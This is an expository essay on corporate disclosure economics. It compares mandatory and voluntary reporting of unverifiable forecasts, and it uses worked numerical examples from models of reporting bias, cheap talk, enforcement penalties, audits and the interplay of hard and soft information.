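Einhorn and Ziv find that a mandate helps readers, whereas in the 100-firm example readers learn nothing under a mandate. The results differ mainly because managers in Einhorn and Ziv's model can always distinguish themselves by claiming a little more. In the example, "good" is the highest possible claim, so firms bunch there, as they do at the top of the scale in Kartik's model.

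Removing this ceiling from the example turns the mandate from a useless rule into the best possible one. Suppose managers can report any number and an overstatement costs 0.004 times its square, so that a bad firm that claims to be worth 100 still loses 40. Under a mandate, good firms now claim to be worth about 158. This costs a good firm only about 13, but it would cost a bad firm 100, which is all it could gain, so bad firms admit that they are bad. Readers don't take the claim of 158 literally, but they learn every firm's value, so informativeness is the full 2,500. When silence is allowed, the good firms that speak claim 125 and no bad firm poses as a good one, but informativeness is only 625.

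There is a limit to how reassuring a statement about risk can be, because a probability can't be lower than zero and no phrase is more reassuring than "negligible". A manager who honestly believes that his risk is negligible therefore can't make a stronger claim to distinguish himself from one who is bluffing. Earnings forecasts have no obvious upper limit, although an extreme one may lead to a lawsuit. The case for allowing silence is therefore probably stronger for judgements of risk than for forecasts of earnings or sales.

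### When readers don't know what the manager wants

Readers can subtract the right amount from a report only if they know how strongly its author wanted to mislead them. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) dropped the assumption that readers know this. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out their model, in which each manager gives the share price a weight $x$ that investors can't observe. A manager with a high $x$ strongly wants the price to rise and exaggerates a lot, while one with a negative $x$ wants it to fall and understates. Managers do sometimes understate. Rahman (2012), in *A Review of Firms’ Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, mentions managers who are about to receive stock options, which are worth more if the price is low on the day of the award, and firms that fear political attention.

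The manager chooses his bias $b$ to maximise $xP - cb^2/2$, where $P$ is the price. If the price rises by $\beta$ for each point in the report, he chooses $b = \beta x/c$. Investors therefore see the firm's value plus a bias that varies from manager to manager in a way they can't predict. They can subtract the average bias, but the variation remains as noise. When the manager knows the firm's value exactly, the response of the price to the report satisfies

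$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + (\beta/c)^2\,\sigma_x^2}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of firm value and $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of managers' motives. In this case $\beta$ is also the share of the variance in value that readers learn.

Suppose firms' values have a standard deviation of 10, so that informativeness can be at most 100, and let $c = 0.05$. If every manager has a weight of exactly 1 and investors know it, then $\beta = 1$. Every manager overstates by 20, investors subtract 20, and informativeness is 100. Now suppose the weights vary, with the same average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then $\beta$ falls to one half. The average overstatement halves to 10, but about one manager in six understates and a similar number overstate by more than 20. Informativeness also halves, to 50.

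*How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) separates investors' uncertainty about the firm from their uncertainty about the manager's motives. If investors know more about the firm from other sources, such as analysts or competitors' accounts, they rely less on the manager's report, and he exaggerates less. The price responds more to his report if they know more about his motives, and he then exaggerates more.

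Higher penalties do help in Fischer and Verrecchia's model. If $c$ doubles to 0.1 in the case with varied motives, the average overstatement falls from 10 to about 7, and informativeness rises from 50 to 68. Readers would also benefit from learning more about managers' motives. Much of this is hard information, since a manager's pay contract and shareholdings are on record, and a law can require firms to publish them without asking anyone for a forecast. But some motives leave no record. In Feller and Schäfer's model in *Deceiving Two Masters*, a manager distorts his reports to impress future employers. If investors don't know how much this matters to him, his distortions are noise to them.

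Unknown motives make a required report less useful, but a noisy report is still better than none. In the case above, readers who would otherwise have heard nothing gain 50 from a mandate. A mandate can leave readers worse off only if it also spoils reports they would have received anyway. This could happen if the managers who volunteer forecasts mostly have motives that investors understand. A mandate would add forecasts from managers whose motives are obscure, and if readers couldn't tell the two groups apart, they would have to discount every forecast. Readers face the same problem in the 100-firm example, because the forced claims are worded exactly like the sincere ones. If readers can see which firms would have spoken voluntarily, for instance from their record before the law changed, much of the harm disappears.

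### When lying costs nothing

Einhorn and Ziv's conclusions also require lying to be costly. If it is free, reports become cheap talk that investors ignore, and managers stay silent to avoid the cost of reporting. A mandate would then produce reports that contain no information. It would not reduce what investors learn, since they already learn nothing when disclosure is voluntary.

In real markets, managers volunteer forecasts and share prices respond, which seems inconsistent with the prediction that investors ignore unverifiable statements. Several researchers have tried to explain why such statements influence investors even if no court punishes a false one. Their models bear on the argument about mandates because they show where the credibility of voluntary statements might come from, and so what a mandate could damage.

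A manager's voluntary disclosures can be credible because he expects to deal with the same investor again. Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, shows that when the two meet repeatedly, the manager almost always tells the truth, even though lying carries no direct penalty. This holds if he is patient enough, later accounting reports are useful enough for checking what he said, and investors judge his record over a long enough period.

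The second of these conditions is the harder one for soft information to meet. Suppose that investors' trust is worth 10 a year to a manager, perhaps through cheaper finance, and that a lie would bring him 50 once. If the next accounts are certain to expose the lie, he loses 10 in every later year. He then stays honest as long as he values next year's income at least 83% as much as this year's, which most managers probably do. If the accounts expose only one lie in ten, the figure rises to 98%. If nothing ever exposes the lie, he will lie however much he values future income. Stocken's conditions fit quarterly earnings forecasts well but hardly fit estimates of very rare events.

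Reputation can keep a manager honest under a mandate too. But whenever the news is bad, a mandate forces him to either admit it or lie and damage his reputation, and an impatient manager is more likely to lie. A manager who may stay silent can avoid that choice. This favours discretion in much the same way as the 100-firm example does, though it also means investors hear less in bad years, when they might most want to know.

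A firm's statements can also be credible because they reach a second audience. The firm may want investors to think well of its market but competitors to think badly of it. Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, models this conflict, and lecture slides by Raghunandan (2015), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, work through the model. A firm knows how strong demand is, but its competitor and investors don't. It makes a public statement and sells some of its shares to raise a fixed sum, and then both firms decide how much to produce. If the statement is optimistic, investors accept a smaller share of the firm for their money, but the competitor produces more, which lowers the firm's profits.

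In a numerical version of the model, the product's price is $t$ minus the total quantity that the two firms produce, production costs nothing, and $t$ is equally likely to take any value from 50 to 100. The firm needs to raise about 202 and says that demand is either "weak" or "strong", with the boundary at 75. After "weak", the competitor produces 21 units and investors demand 45% of the firm. After "strong", the competitor produces 29 units and investors demand 23%. A firm that knows $t$ is 75 would earn a profit of 733 after saying "weak" and 525 after saying "strong", but its present owners would keep about 403 in either case. Firms with stronger demand do better by saying "strong", and firms with weaker demand do better by saying "weak". The two words convey three quarters of what there is to know about demand, although nobody can check them and no one is punished for lying.

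The firm's statement is informative only if investors and the competitor both hear it. Raghunandan's slides show that private messages convey nothing, because the firm would always say "strong" to investors and "weak" to the competitor. A public statement also conveys nothing if the firm needs to raise so much money that it cares only about investors, or so little that it cares only about the competitor.

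In Gigler's model, the risk of helping a competitor makes a good report believable, whereas competition is usually seen as a reason for silence. But how much a firm reveals depends on the setting. Newman and Sansing (1993), in *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, had earlier studied a firm that speaks both to its shareholders and to a company that might enter its market. In Rahman's summary of their model, the firm tells the truth if the other company is certain to enter or certain to stay out, since lying can't change the decision. When entry is possible and would be very damaging, the firm gives only a range. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show more generally that the presence of one audience can either strengthen or weaken the credibility of what a speaker tells the other.

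These models give some support to the view that public soft statements can be informative without a legal duty. They help less in deciding whether a duty would do harm. In Gigler's model, a firm required to say "weak" or "strong" would say the same thing as one that chose to speak, because the competitor and the investors would still give it opposing incentives. A mandate to send the forecast to a regulator in confidence would have a different effect, because it would remove one of the audiences that kept the firm honest.

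### What silent managers hide

Allowing silence also has a drawback, and how serious it is depends on what managers hide. In most of the models above they hide the worst news, which is usually what readers most want to know. Hummel and colleagues show that this result follows from assuming that managers want a high price whatever the firm is worth. In their model a manager can stay silent or be vague but can't make a statement that later proves false. If his preferred price rises faster than the firm's value, he publishes extreme news, both good and bad, and keeps moderate news to himself.

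They think the evidence fits this second pattern better, because several studies have found that firms are more likely to disclose extremely bad news than moderately bad news. None of those studies tested the model directly. If the pattern holds, the firms that stay silent are mainly those of middling value, investors' estimates of their value are not far wrong, and readers lose little information when managers are allowed to keep quiet.

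The evidence from earnings forecasts is encouraging for quarterly earnings, where bad news will come out within months and managers fear lawsuits if it arrives as a surprise. But it may not apply to a manager who privately thinks a disaster is somewhat likely. He has much less reason to volunteer very bad news, because no scheduled report will reveal what he believed, and nobody will ask if the disaster never happens.

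## The view that soft information should be required, with penalties and checks

A manager who privately fears a disaster may have little reason to say so, but other people may gain a lot from hearing it. The case for a mandate starts from this difference. A firm deciding whether to report something considers its own share price, costs and legal position, but ignores what the report is worth to everyone else. It may therefore disclose too little even if its own investors interpret its silence correctly.

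An externality is an effect that a decision has on people who didn't make it. Dye studied two kinds of disclosure externality in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosures* (1990). A financial externality changes what investors believe about other firms. For example, Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, describe how Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans and other banks followed with similar announcements. A real externality changes what other firms do and earn, as when a competitor hears that demand is strong and produces more. Kim (2019), in *Spillover Effects of Financial Reporting on Public Firms' Corporate Investment*, looks for a real externality in how much other firms invest.

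Financial externalities can be large. For example, ten firms might have values that each have a variance of 100, with a correlation of 0.6 between any two. If one firm reveals its exact value and the others say nothing, informativeness is 100 for that firm and 36 for each of the other nine, or 324 for the nine together. About three quarters of what readers learn is therefore about the other firms, and the firm that paid for the report gets nothing for providing that information.

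The effect shrinks when the other firms make their own disclosures. If one of the nine already publishes a forecast with an error variance of 100, the first firm's report reduces readers' uncertainty about that firm by only 11, instead of 36. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Intertemporal Variation in the Externalities of Peer-Firm Disclosures* (2016) likewise argues that investors in real markets rely on other firms' disclosures mainly when a firm's own are scarce.

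An externality doesn't automatically justify a mandate. Dye compared the disclosures firms would choose with those an ideal regulator would require. How closely they match depends on the kind of externality, how firms' cash flows move together, and how much weight the regulator gives to existing shareholders relative to outside investors. Where they match, the regulator doesn't need to write rules. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (2000), another model of disclosure externalities, compares two methods of regulation and finds that neither is always better.

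The evidence is also thin. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, reviewed the empirical research and found very little on externalities, although they consider such evidence central to the economic case for regulation. But most of that research concerns investors, and the argument seems stronger when the people at risk are outside the market. The neighbours of a chemical plant may own none of its shares and buy none of its products, so the firm earns nothing by telling them what they most want to know.

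For these reasons, the public may want more information than firms volunteer. A mandate would not necessarily supply it, because a false forecast is no more useful to the neighbours than to investors. Supporters of a mandate therefore also have to say what firms should report and what would keep them honest.

### Compelling only the bad news

Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021), in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, propose requiring disclosure only of bad news. Firms worth less than a lower threshold must report, those above an upper threshold choose to report, and those in between stay silent. Xue (2019), in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement*, gives the full derivation.

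The reason for the rule is that, in this model, every report costs money to verify, and firms with good news report too often when disclosure is voluntary. Suppose firms' values follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and verification costs 20. Without a law, firms worth more than 109.6 report, and investors pay 89.6 for a silent firm. A firm worth 112 pays 20 to prove its value because investors would otherwise group it with firms worth much less. Its report also lowers the average value of the firms that stay silent, which pushes others to report. As a group, firms gain nothing from this spending, since the average price equals the average value whatever they report.

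If the law requires every firm worth less than 68.1 to report, investors no longer suspect that silent firms are worth very little. They pay 94.5 for a silent firm, and the threshold for voluntary reports rises to 114.5, so the firm worth 112 no longer pays to report. About 6% of firms report because the law requires it and 23% report voluntarily, for a total of 29%, compared with 32% without the law. Informativeness still rises from 268 to 297 out of a possible 400, because the compulsory reports reveal extreme values, while the voluntary reports that are lost would have revealed fairly ordinary ones. The mandate therefore produces fewer reports but more information, the opposite of its effect in the 100-firm example.

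Two conditions determine the lower threshold $\theta$ and the upper threshold $\tau$, where $x$ is a firm's value, $f$ is the density of values and $c$ is the cost of a report:

$$\tau - c = E[x \mid \theta \le x \le \tau], \qquad f(\theta) = f(\tau)\,\frac{d\tau}{d\theta}$$

The first makes a firm at the upper threshold indifferent between reporting and silence. Under the second, the law should extend the duty to progressively better firms until each extra compulsory report prevents only one voluntary report.

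The saving is greater when reports are cheap. If a report costs 4 instead of 20 in the example, almost every firm reports voluntarily. Under the efficient law, firms below 94.7 must report, those above 102.7 volunteer, and the 16% in between can stay silent. Firms spend 16% less on reports, and readers lose only about 0.2% of the information.

The result depends on how firm values are distributed. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a report costs 10, the firms that stay silent always span 20 points. Requiring the worst firms to report shifts that range upwards, so each compulsory report replaces one voluntary report and the total cost of reporting stays the same. In this case, Xue finds that the efficient law requires no disclosure.

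Accounting rules already require less certainty for reporting bad news than good news. A firm must write down an asset that has lost value, for example, but often can't record a gain until it is more certain. Bertomeu and Magee (2015), in *Mandatory disclosure and asymmetry in financial reporting*, find that managers themselves would vote for such rules, and that the bias towards reporting bad news grows as information becomes easier to verify.

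Most soft information fits the model poorly, because the model includes only truthful reports and perfect enforcement. Xue describes a firm that starts with soft information and pays for records and an audit to make it hard. He excludes information that no amount of money can make credible. The efficient law also covers fewer firms when managers know less. In the example with a cost of 20, it covers about one firm in 18. If the noise in the manager's own estimate were as large as the variation in firm value, it would cover only about one in 2,000. So the model supports a duty to report a failed test much better than a duty to report a vague worry. However, it leaves out harm to third parties, which could justify a wider duty.

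### How a duty to speak can make lying more expensive

The 100-firm example assumed that a false claim costs a bad firm 40 whether or not the law requires a statement. Supporters of a mandate can reasonably object that the duty itself raises this cost. When firms could stay silent and lying cost 40, informativeness was 300. Under a mandate with cost $c$ between 50 and 100, it is $50c - 2{,}500$, which exceeds 300 once $c$ is above 56. A mandate that raised the cost of lying from 40 to 60 would therefore help readers, even though 60 is below the break-even cost of 62.5 that applies when lying costs the same under both rules.

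There are good reasons to expect a duty to disclose to raise the cost of lying somewhat. A firm that says nothing leaves no statement for a court to compare with its internal documents. A firm that is required to speak answers a set question on a known date, usually over someone's signature, so it is harder for the firm to claim later that readers misunderstood. But this argument works only if the duty itself raises that cost. If the legislature could punish voluntary falsehoods just as heavily, the break-even cost would be 62.5 again.

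Requiring a statement can also turn an omission into an offence. A half-truth is a statement that is true but misleading because of what it leaves out. Kinni (2023), in *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News*, gives the example of a company that announces the loss of one major customer while knowing that another is likely to leave. American securities law forbids such omissions, although people disagree about what counts as one. If the company had announced nothing, there would have been no statement for the omission to make misleading.

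*On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* (Dye and Beyer, 2022) models a manager who has two pieces of information and wants investors to value the firm highly. In the model, a ban on half-truths leads managers to disclose more, even though a manager who can't tell part of the story could choose to tell none of it. If half-truths are legal, investors suspect that a manager who reports good news is holding back bad news, and they discount the good news. A ban removes this suspicion, so disclosures bring a higher price, and managers release news that wouldn't previously have been good enough to announce. Investors also become more suspicious of silence under the ban.

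Dye and Beyer also studied a duty to update, which obliges a firm to correct an earlier statement when new information contradicts it. The duty didn't change what managers disclosed at first, but it led them to disclose more later. According to Kinni, Elon Musk probably came under such a duty when he dropped his plan to take Tesla private, because he had tweeted in 2018 that he had secured the funding.

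Both rules are a compromise between a mandate and full discretion, because they leave a manager free to say nothing. Beyer herself is reluctant to base policy on the models, partly because real investors may not be fully rational. Managers also have an obvious way around the duty to update, which doesn't currently apply if the original statement was vague. This could encourage them to be vague in their forecasts, where vagueness is easiest.

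### Penalties for hiding bad news

A law can also punish firms for hiding bad news without requiring a statement from every firm. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) begins with the case of GlaxoSmithKline. In 2012 the drug company agreed to a $3 billion settlement that covered its failure to disclose information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed.

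In the model, a firm's value switches between high and low over time, and only the manager sees it. Proving a high value costs money, while admitting a low one is free. If the manager hides a low value, outsiders may discover it, and he then faces an expected legal penalty.

A one-period version with 50 good firms worth 100 each and 50 bad ones worth 0 shows the main effect. A good firm can prove its quality by paying 40. Without a penalty for concealment, all the good firms pay, readers learn every firm's value, and informativeness is 2,500. Now suppose a bad firm that stays silent faces an expected penalty of 80. Investors start to treat silence as a good sign and pay 80 for a silent firm. Good firms then stop paying for proof, because they get 80 by staying silent and only 60 by proving their quality. On average, 37.5 of the bad firms admit they are bad and 12.5 stay silent like the good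 ones, so informativeness falls to 1,500.

Because of the penalty, good firms no longer need to prove anything, so they stop disclosing their good news. Readers know less, but the good firms save 2,000 in total, while the bad firms that hide expect to lose 1,000. The outcome is the same as under the earlier mandate when lying costs 80, because readers now interpret silence as they did the word "good".

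In the full model, managers with good news stay silent while the firm is only moderately undervalued, and pay to prove the news once the share price has fallen far enough. Managers with bad news disclose it only some of the time. If they always did, investors would value every silent firm as a good one, and some bad firms would start hiding their news again. Marinovic and Varas conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to inform investors, especially when proving good news would help competitors.

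The model also includes a whistle-blower who decides whether to investigate. American law gives whistle-blowers in some fraud cases 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. With a whistle-blower in the model, some concealment remains however large the penalty, because nobody would pay to investigate if every firm were honest. In the model, the whistle-blower tends to investigate firms that have performed poorly and been silent for a long time.

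*Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) studies what happens when the law requires firms to disclose bad news but regulators catch only some of those that hide it. As in Dye's 1985 model, some managers have no information. The chance of detection rises with the severity of the offence, and a firm that is caught must reveal its value and pay a penalty.

Their formulas extend the earlier example, in which half of managers were informed and those whose firms were worth more than 41.4 reported voluntarily. Suppose the law requires informed managers to report any value below 20. The chance of catching a silent firm falls steadily from 100% for a worthless firm to zero for one worth 20, and the penalty equals the amount by which investors would have overpaid. Managers gain from hiding a value whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Informed managers whose firms are worth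 less than 10 therefore comply, those whose firms are worth between 10 and 20 break the law, and the threshold for voluntary reports rises to 44.7. With perfect enforcement, every informed manager with a value below 20 would comply, and the threshold would be 46.5.

Stronger enforcement thus produces more compulsory reports of bad news and fewer voluntary reports of moderately good news. In Franke and Simons's numerical results, fewer firms' values become public, yet average mispricing falls because the firms that now reveal bad news were badly overpriced, while those that stop volunteering good news are only slightly underpriced. A regulator who judged enforcement by the number of reports would therefore wrongly conclude that it wasn't working.

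They also find that catching more offenders deters concealment better than raising fines. At the penalty in the example, a 10% increase in the chance of detection has the same effect on compliance as a 20% increase in the fine. A firm that is caught loses the inflated price and also pays the fine, so a higher fine increases only part of its loss.

In these models, a court must be able to establish that the manager had bad news. In the Avandia case, two studies were available as evidence. A manager who suspects that a risk is higher than he admits may leave no such evidence. Franke and Simons also assume that any report a firm makes is true. The models' results therefore apply to soft information only to the extent that someone can check what managers believed.

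### What auditors and certifiers can add

An auditor can sometimes make that check before anything goes wrong. If a firm forecasts that sales will grow from 100 to 120, an auditor can confirm last year's figure, redo the arithmetic, check whether signed orders support the growth assumption, and see whether the firm used the same method last year. The auditor can't confirm that sales will reach 120.

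The auditor can also compare the forecast with the firm's internal budget. If managers are planning for sales of 105, a published forecast of 120 is dishonest even if sales later reach 120. An auditor can therefore detect reporting bias from a written record of what the firm believed, without waiting for the outcome. This makes an audit more useful for soft information than it first appears, though a manager who expects one may avoid putting his doubts in writing.

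An audit can be worthwhile even if it misses some lies. In the 100-firm example, the cost of 40 could represent a 20% chance of paying 200. If an audit of compulsory statements raised that chance to 30%, the expected cost would be 60. Informativeness under a mandate would then be 500, compared with 300 when silence is allowed and nobody audits.

How much an outside checker reveals also depends on who pays. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that a certifier without competitors may choose to reveal only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and still take much of the gain from trade. In an extreme case, firms are worth anything from 0 to 100, and a certifier charges 49 for a certificate that every applicant receives. Investors assume that a firm without a certificate is worthless, so almost every firm buys one. Investors therefore learn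 almost nothing from the certificate, and certified firms sell for 50, the average value, of which the certifier receives 49.

Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could charge 20 to prove a firm's exact value. A firm worth 90 would then keep 70 instead of 1, and once the best firms had switched, the old certificate would lose its value.

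Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, distinguish two services that Lizzeri's model does not separate. A certifier can get sellers to reveal what they already know, and it can run tests that produce new facts. In their main example, a product's quality is either high or low, and the seller knows only how likely it is to be high. The certifier sells the same uninformative certificate at many prices, and buyers can see which price a seller chose. A seller who puts the chance of high quality at 50% pays 0.25, and one who puts it at 80% pays 0.64. Each price equals what the seller can earn once buyers correctly infer that chance from the price. No seller gains by exaggerating, and buyers learn everything the sellers know without any tests.

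A monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal their private knowledge as fully as it can, but it runs too few tests. An accurate test is worth most to sellers who are confident of passing. If the certifier offered accurate tests to weak sellers, strong sellers would want the weak sellers' cheaper contract, and the certifier would have to leave strong sellers more profit to keep them from taking it. In the example, it runs no tests. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage new testing, since sellers' private knowledge comes out anyway. Their point about testing seems more robust than the pricing scheme, in which sellers tell the truth only because they are indifferent between that and lying.

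Even a regulator who cares only about transparency might not want the most accurate test if its accuracy leads sellers to hide the result. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-seeking certifier leaves some sellers uninformed, which lets the others stay silent and pass as uninformed, as in Dye's 1985 model. A regulator would prefer a less precise test that conveys more information to the market.

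### The problem of empty answers

Penalties and audits work only if the disclosed statement could be false. A bad firm can often satisfy a mandate with a sentence such as "we face various risks that could affect our results", which would be true whatever happened. Lawyers call such text boilerplate, and opponents of mandates expect them to produce a lot of it.

The objection that mandates produce boilerplate is in tension with the worry that they cause lying. In the 100-firm example, a mandate ruined the information because bad firms could only confess or lie. If the law accepted an empty phrase, bad firms could use it instead, and so could the sixty firms with innocent reasons for silence. The phrase would mean the same as silence, and readers would learn what they learned without the mandate. The law would then be useless, but it would do little harm beyond the work of writing and reading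 the boilerplate.

Supporters of a mandate reply that the law can specify what a disclosure must contain. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives the exact energy use and expected cost. A rule for forecasts could require a number, a range, a date and the assumptions behind them. A firm that predicts growth of 4% to 6% is plainly wrong if sales don't grow, while one that predicts "solid performance" can defend its forecast whatever happens.

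A rule could also require many small predictions instead of one large judgement. Say a firm makes 20 predictions for the coming year and claims to be 90% sure of each. If its confidence were justified and the predictions were independent, the chance of 12 or fewer coming true would be about 1 in 2,400. An outsider can't verify any of the predictions when the firm makes them, but a year later the full set of results is good evidence of whether the firm's confidence was justified.

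A bad firm can't give an empty answer to a precise question, so it must either admit the problem or lie. Precise questions therefore help readers only if enforcement deters enough lying, and a legislature that prescribes the content but neglects enforcement could do more harm than one that tolerates boilerplate. The format of the answer also matters, because if a form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", honest and dishonest firms will cluster at "low".

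Yearly predictions can't directly test a firm's judgement about a catastrophe that may never happen. A law can still require the firm to publish the tests it ran, its assumptions and the results that would have changed its conclusion. An auditor can check much of this against the firm's records, but not whether the conclusion was right.

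## Whether required facts weaken the unverifiable statements made beside them

A law that requires only hard information avoids most of these enforcement problems, because an auditor can check each item when the firm reports it. Firms remain free to say what they like about the future, but a required fact can change how readers interpret the forecast beside it. It can also change what the manager volunteers and even how he runs the firm.

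*A Theory of Hard and Soft Information* (Bertomeu and Marinovic, 2016) studies how readers interpret verified facts and unverifiable claims together. A manager can pay an outsider to verify one part of his firm's value, but he can only make claims about the rest. An early draft, *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information* (2011), compares him to a job applicant who can prove some of his skills with a degree but cannot prove that he can lead a team. Honest managers always report the truth, while strategic managers say whatever brings the highest price. Investors know how common each type is, but not which type a particular manager is.

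### Why investors believe modest claims

Suppose first that nobody can verify anything. Firms are worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and half of managers are honest. A strategic manager always makes a high claim, so a low claim can only come from an honest manager and investors believe it. They can't fully believe a high claim. The most they will pay for one is the price $p$ at which they break even:

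$$p - 50 = \frac{(100-p)^2}{200}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 58.6.$$

A strategic manager's firm is worth 50 on average, so the left side is how much investors overpay for it. The right side is how much they underpay for honest firms worth more than $p$, averaged over all honest firms. Investors therefore pay the claimed value for any claim up to 58.6, and 58.6 for any higher claim.

Here readers learn bad news exactly but can't tell good news from lies. Informativeness is 261, the same as in the earlier example from Dye's model, where readers learned good news exactly but couldn't tell bad news from a lack of information.

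Strategic managers can't all claim 100, because a claim of 95 would then look honest and bring a higher price. They spread their claims between 58.6 and 100, with more of them near 100, and overstate by 36 on average. When investors trust managers more, fraud is rarer but each fraud is larger. If 90% of managers are honest, investors believe claims up to 76, and the average overstatement rises to 42.

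In his interview with Chipman, Marinovic drew on this result to suggest that frauds as large as Enron and WorldCom may have happened in the United States because investors there trust what they read, and that frequent small frauds may be a better reason for new rules than a few huge ones. The evidence for this is weak. In *Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information*, Bertomeu and Marinovic (2012) plot the corrections that American firms made to their accounts before 2002 and find that the average misstatement was larger when corrections were less frequent, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

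### Who pays for verification

Now suppose part of the firm's value is hard, meaning it can be verified. This part can be worth anything from 0 to 40, and an auditor will verify it for a fee of 8. The soft part is worth 0 or 60 with equal probability, and half of managers are again honest. A manager who doesn't hire the auditor just announces a total.

Honest managers whose soft part is worth 0 never hire the auditor. They announce a total of 40 or less, and investors believe them because a strategic manager would have claimed more. Investors do doubt the claims of honest managers whose soft part is worth 60 and of all strategic managers. Both groups hire the auditor if their hard part is worth at least 16, as it is for 60% of them.

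Firms that rely on soft reports alone are therefore worth less on average than firms that pay for an audit (35, compared with 68), but their managers are more likely to be honest (64%, compared with 33%). Strategic managers pay for an audit more often because they always want to make the kind of claim that investors doubt.

Marinovic advises investors to be more wary of soft claims from a firm that provides a lot of hard information. In this example the advice is right on average, but it doesn't help a reader who has already seen the claim itself. Two thirds of the managers who claim the highest soft value are strategic, whether or not they hired the auditor. Firms that skip the audit look more honest as a group only because they include all the managers who make modest claims.

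Even if verification were free, some firms wouldn't choose it. An honest manager whose firm has little unverifiable value can already reveal everything without an auditor. If investors trust managers enough, it might even be that no firm verifies anything, because verification proves only part of a firm's value and investors may see it as a bad sign about the rest. Bertomeu and Marinovic point out that this can happen only if investors hold somewhat arbitrary beliefs.

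### What a required fact does to the claim beside it

When firms must publish the hard part, honest managers lose one way to prove their honesty. Suppose the hard and soft parts are each worth 0 or 50, with equal probability, and verification is too expensive for any firm to choose. Half of managers are honest. Without a mandate, every strategic manager claims the maximum of 100, and investors pay 60 for a firm that makes that claim.

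Suppose an honest manager's firm has a hard part worth nothing and a soft part worth 50. He says so, and investors believe him, because a strategic manager would have claimed 100 and been paid 60. If the law then requires every firm to publish a verified figure for its hard part, strategic managers whose hard part is worth nothing can no longer claim 100, so they also claim a soft part worth 50. Investors can't tell them from the honest manager and pay only 33 for the claim.

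The informativeness of reports about the soft part falls from 250 to 208, out of a possible 625, so a reader who cares only about that part is worse off. But readers now know the hard part of every firm's value exactly. Informativeness about the firm's total value rises from 375 to 833, out of a possible 1,250, so investors are much better off overall.

Bertomeu and Marinovic find such a trade-off in their model. They conclude, in a passage quoted by the blog True Economics, that regulation can't increase the supply of one kind of information without reducing the other. The size of the loss varies a lot. In the example with the auditor, a mandate to publish the hard part would reduce what readers learn about the soft part by less than 1%. A good soft part is worth so much in that example that a modest total can only mean the soft part is worth nothing. Honest managers with a good soft part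 therefore can't prove their honesty by reporting a modest total, even without a mandate.

Readers learn less when a firm adds a verified number and an unverifiable one into a single total than when it reports them separately. Say a firm has 30 in cash, which an auditor has checked, and values its brand at 50. If it publishes both numbers, readers can trust the first and discount the second. If it publishes only the total of 80, readers can't distinguish it from a firm that has 10 in cash and values its brand at 70, so they learn almost nothing from the audit of the cash. Marinovic explained to Chipman that a dishonest manager who reports a combined figure can produce nearly any total by adjusting the unverifiable part.

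Soft information can cancel out hard information when the two are added into one number. True Economics goes too far in taking this to mean that it does so whenever both appear in the same report. A legislator can largely avoid the problem by requiring firms to show verified and unverified items separately, and should be suspicious of any overall score that combines test results with judgement.

### When managers work towards the published figure

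Disclosing verifiable facts can also do harm without making any statement less credible. Edmans, Heinle and Huang study a manager who can publish this year's earnings but can't prove what his firm will be worth in the long run. Spending on research or staff training raises long-run value but reduces this year's earnings, so investors who see low earnings can't tell whether the firm is investing or is weak.

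A simplified version of their model shows the cost. Half of the firms are ordinary firms worth 100, which always have low earnings. The other half are strong firms worth 115, and investing in full would add another 20. A strong firm that invests a fraction $\lambda$ of the full amount has low earnings with probability $\lambda^2$. Its manager cares equally about today's share price and the firm's long-run value.

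If firms publish no earnings, the manager has no reason to hold back. He invests in full, and his firm is worth 135. If all firms publish their earnings, he invests only half as much, and his firm is worth 125. At that level he has a one in four chance of reporting low earnings, and low earnings would reduce the share price from 125 to 105. The condition for his choice is

$$2\lambda\,(125 - 105) = 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12.$$

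The left side is the expected fall in the share price from a little more investment, and the right side is the gain in long-run value.

Publication makes prices more accurate, cutting investors' average squared error from 306 to 63, but it also lowers the average firm's value from 117.5 to 112.5. This problem would disappear if managers could publish long-run value itself. It arises because the law can require managers to publish only one of the two things that matter, and they shift their effort towards that one.

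Edmans and colleagues cite several companies that resisted publishing figures for this reason. When Google went public, it said it wouldn't give earnings guidance because that would encourage short-term thinking. Porsche lost its place in a German share index in 2001 after refusing to report quarterly. These explanations are fairly weak evidence, because a manager who simply disliked scrutiny would say the same.

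The simplified version leaves out a benefit of publishing earnings. An investor who may have to sell in a hurry risks trading with someone who knows more. Precise earnings reduce this risk, so the firm can raise money more cheaply. The best level of disclosure therefore depends on the firm's investment opportunities. A firm with poor opportunities loses little by publishing precise earnings, and one with excellent opportunities will invest anyway. Only firms in between do better with vague earnings.

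Those firms may be unable to stay vague. A manager might promise not to publish precise earnings, but if he invests and earnings turn out well anyway, he will want to announce them. Investors then assume that a silent firm has low earnings, and unraveling forces every firm to publish. Edmans and colleagues argue that the government could help by capping disclosure, for instance by letting firms smooth their earnings somewhat.

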